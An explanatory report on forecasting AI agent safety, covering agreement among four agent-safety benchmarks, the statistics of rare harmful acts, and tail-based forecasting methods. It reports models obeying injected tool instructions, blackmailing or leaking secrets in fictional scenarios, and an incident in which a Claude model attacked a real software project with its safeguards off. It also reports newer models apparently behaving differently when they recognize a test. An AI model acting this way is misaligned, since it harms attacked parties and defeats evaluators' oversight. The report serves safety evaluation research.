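Time horizons measure what an agent can do, but a developer also needs to forecast what it will do when it could cause harm. Developers often compare models on a single safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 to see whether four agent-safety benchmarks can substitute for one another.

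One benchmark, R-Judge, is an open-loop test in which the model reads recordings of other agents' runs and judges whether each is unsafe. The other three let the model act. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text its tools return, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks when asked. Too few models completed AgentDojo to compare it with the other benchmarks.

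Across the 18 models that completed the other three benchmarks, the rank correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the share of harmless runs a model recognized as harmless on R-Judge was 0.02. The audit's scores for those models give rank correlations of about 0.38 between R-Judge and InjecAgent and about −0.24 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The models therefore ranked differently on InjecAgent and AgentHarm, even though both benchmarks let them act.

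Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest on AgentHarm but second from last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the tasks.

Small samples can easily give misleading correlations. In an early result from only seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging well and acting safely. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

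A further problem is R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the recordings are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some extent.

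Wang and colleagues also tested whether the safety scores predict anything that general ability does not. The outcomes included success on customer-service tasks, how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. They measured general ability with MMLU and GPQA, a harder science exam. For both the safety score and each outcome, they removed the part of each model's rank that the exams predicted, then correlated what remained.

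| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless runs recognized) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Each figure comes from 19 to 21 models. In the comparison with task success, the audit could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the small values do not rule out a moderate relation. The correlation of 0.72 is clearly positive (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), but both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. One behavioral test therefore predicted another test of much the same behavior. There is little sign of a general safety trait that carries over between tests as general ability does.

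General ability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so models with better exam scores tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison on blackmail and leaks from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Developers may matter more than ability here, since models from different companies with similar exam scores differed in safety. A line fitted to the original 21 models could have given a poor forecast for a model from a new developer.

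### Judging an attack and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared a single model's judgments with its actions in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project while it had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

The institute later replayed the scenario. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Yet it attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. A forecast that used its answers as a proxy for its conduct would have been too optimistic, because the answers seem to have left out whatever led it to attack once it was pursuing a goal.

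Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test, testing itself introduces a distribution shift that depends on the model.

Suppose a model attacks in 2% of the runs it recognizes as tests and 20% of the runs it believes are real. If it recognizes 30% of test runs, testers measure an attack rate of 14.6%. If a newer version recognizes 80% and otherwise behaves the same, they measure 5.6%, although the rate in real use is still 20%. Improved behavior could produce the same drop. Testers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

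### Acts too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare acts. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent test episodes. If its true chance of harm per episode is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million episodes would produce about 3,000 harmful events. To lower the bound to one event per million episodes, testers would need about three million harm-free episodes.

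Tests can easily miss harm that occurs only in unusual situations. Suppose a situation that arises in one episode out of 1,000 makes the agent act harmfully half the time. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a 61% chance of showing no harm, while a million episodes in use would produce about 500 harmful events.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that uses more information than a count of events. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds with the harmful behavior, even if it never does so in the test. Then they study how the highest probabilities are distributed. They convert each one to the score

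$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. If that line has slope $-a$, then testing $m$ times as many queries raises the highest score by about $(\log m)/a$.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior. If the slope $a$ is 6, the riskiest of a million queries would have a chance of about 11%. That chance would be about 3% if $a$ were 10 and about 29% if $a$ were 4, so the forecast depends heavily on a slope that testers estimate from a few extreme queries. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of behaviors such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions in up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

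The method is harder to apply to agents. Testers can calculate the probability of a specific piece of text from the model's token probabilities, however small it is. An agent's harmful act may depend on dozens of steps and on what its tools return, so testers usually have to repeat the whole episode many times to estimate its probability. Running each of 1,000 tasks 1,000 times takes a million episodes.

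The test queries also have to come from the same source as the real ones. The tail of ordinary refund requests is a poor guide to requests from people trying to trick the agent, and the line cannot help predict a dangerous situation if nothing in the test resembles it.
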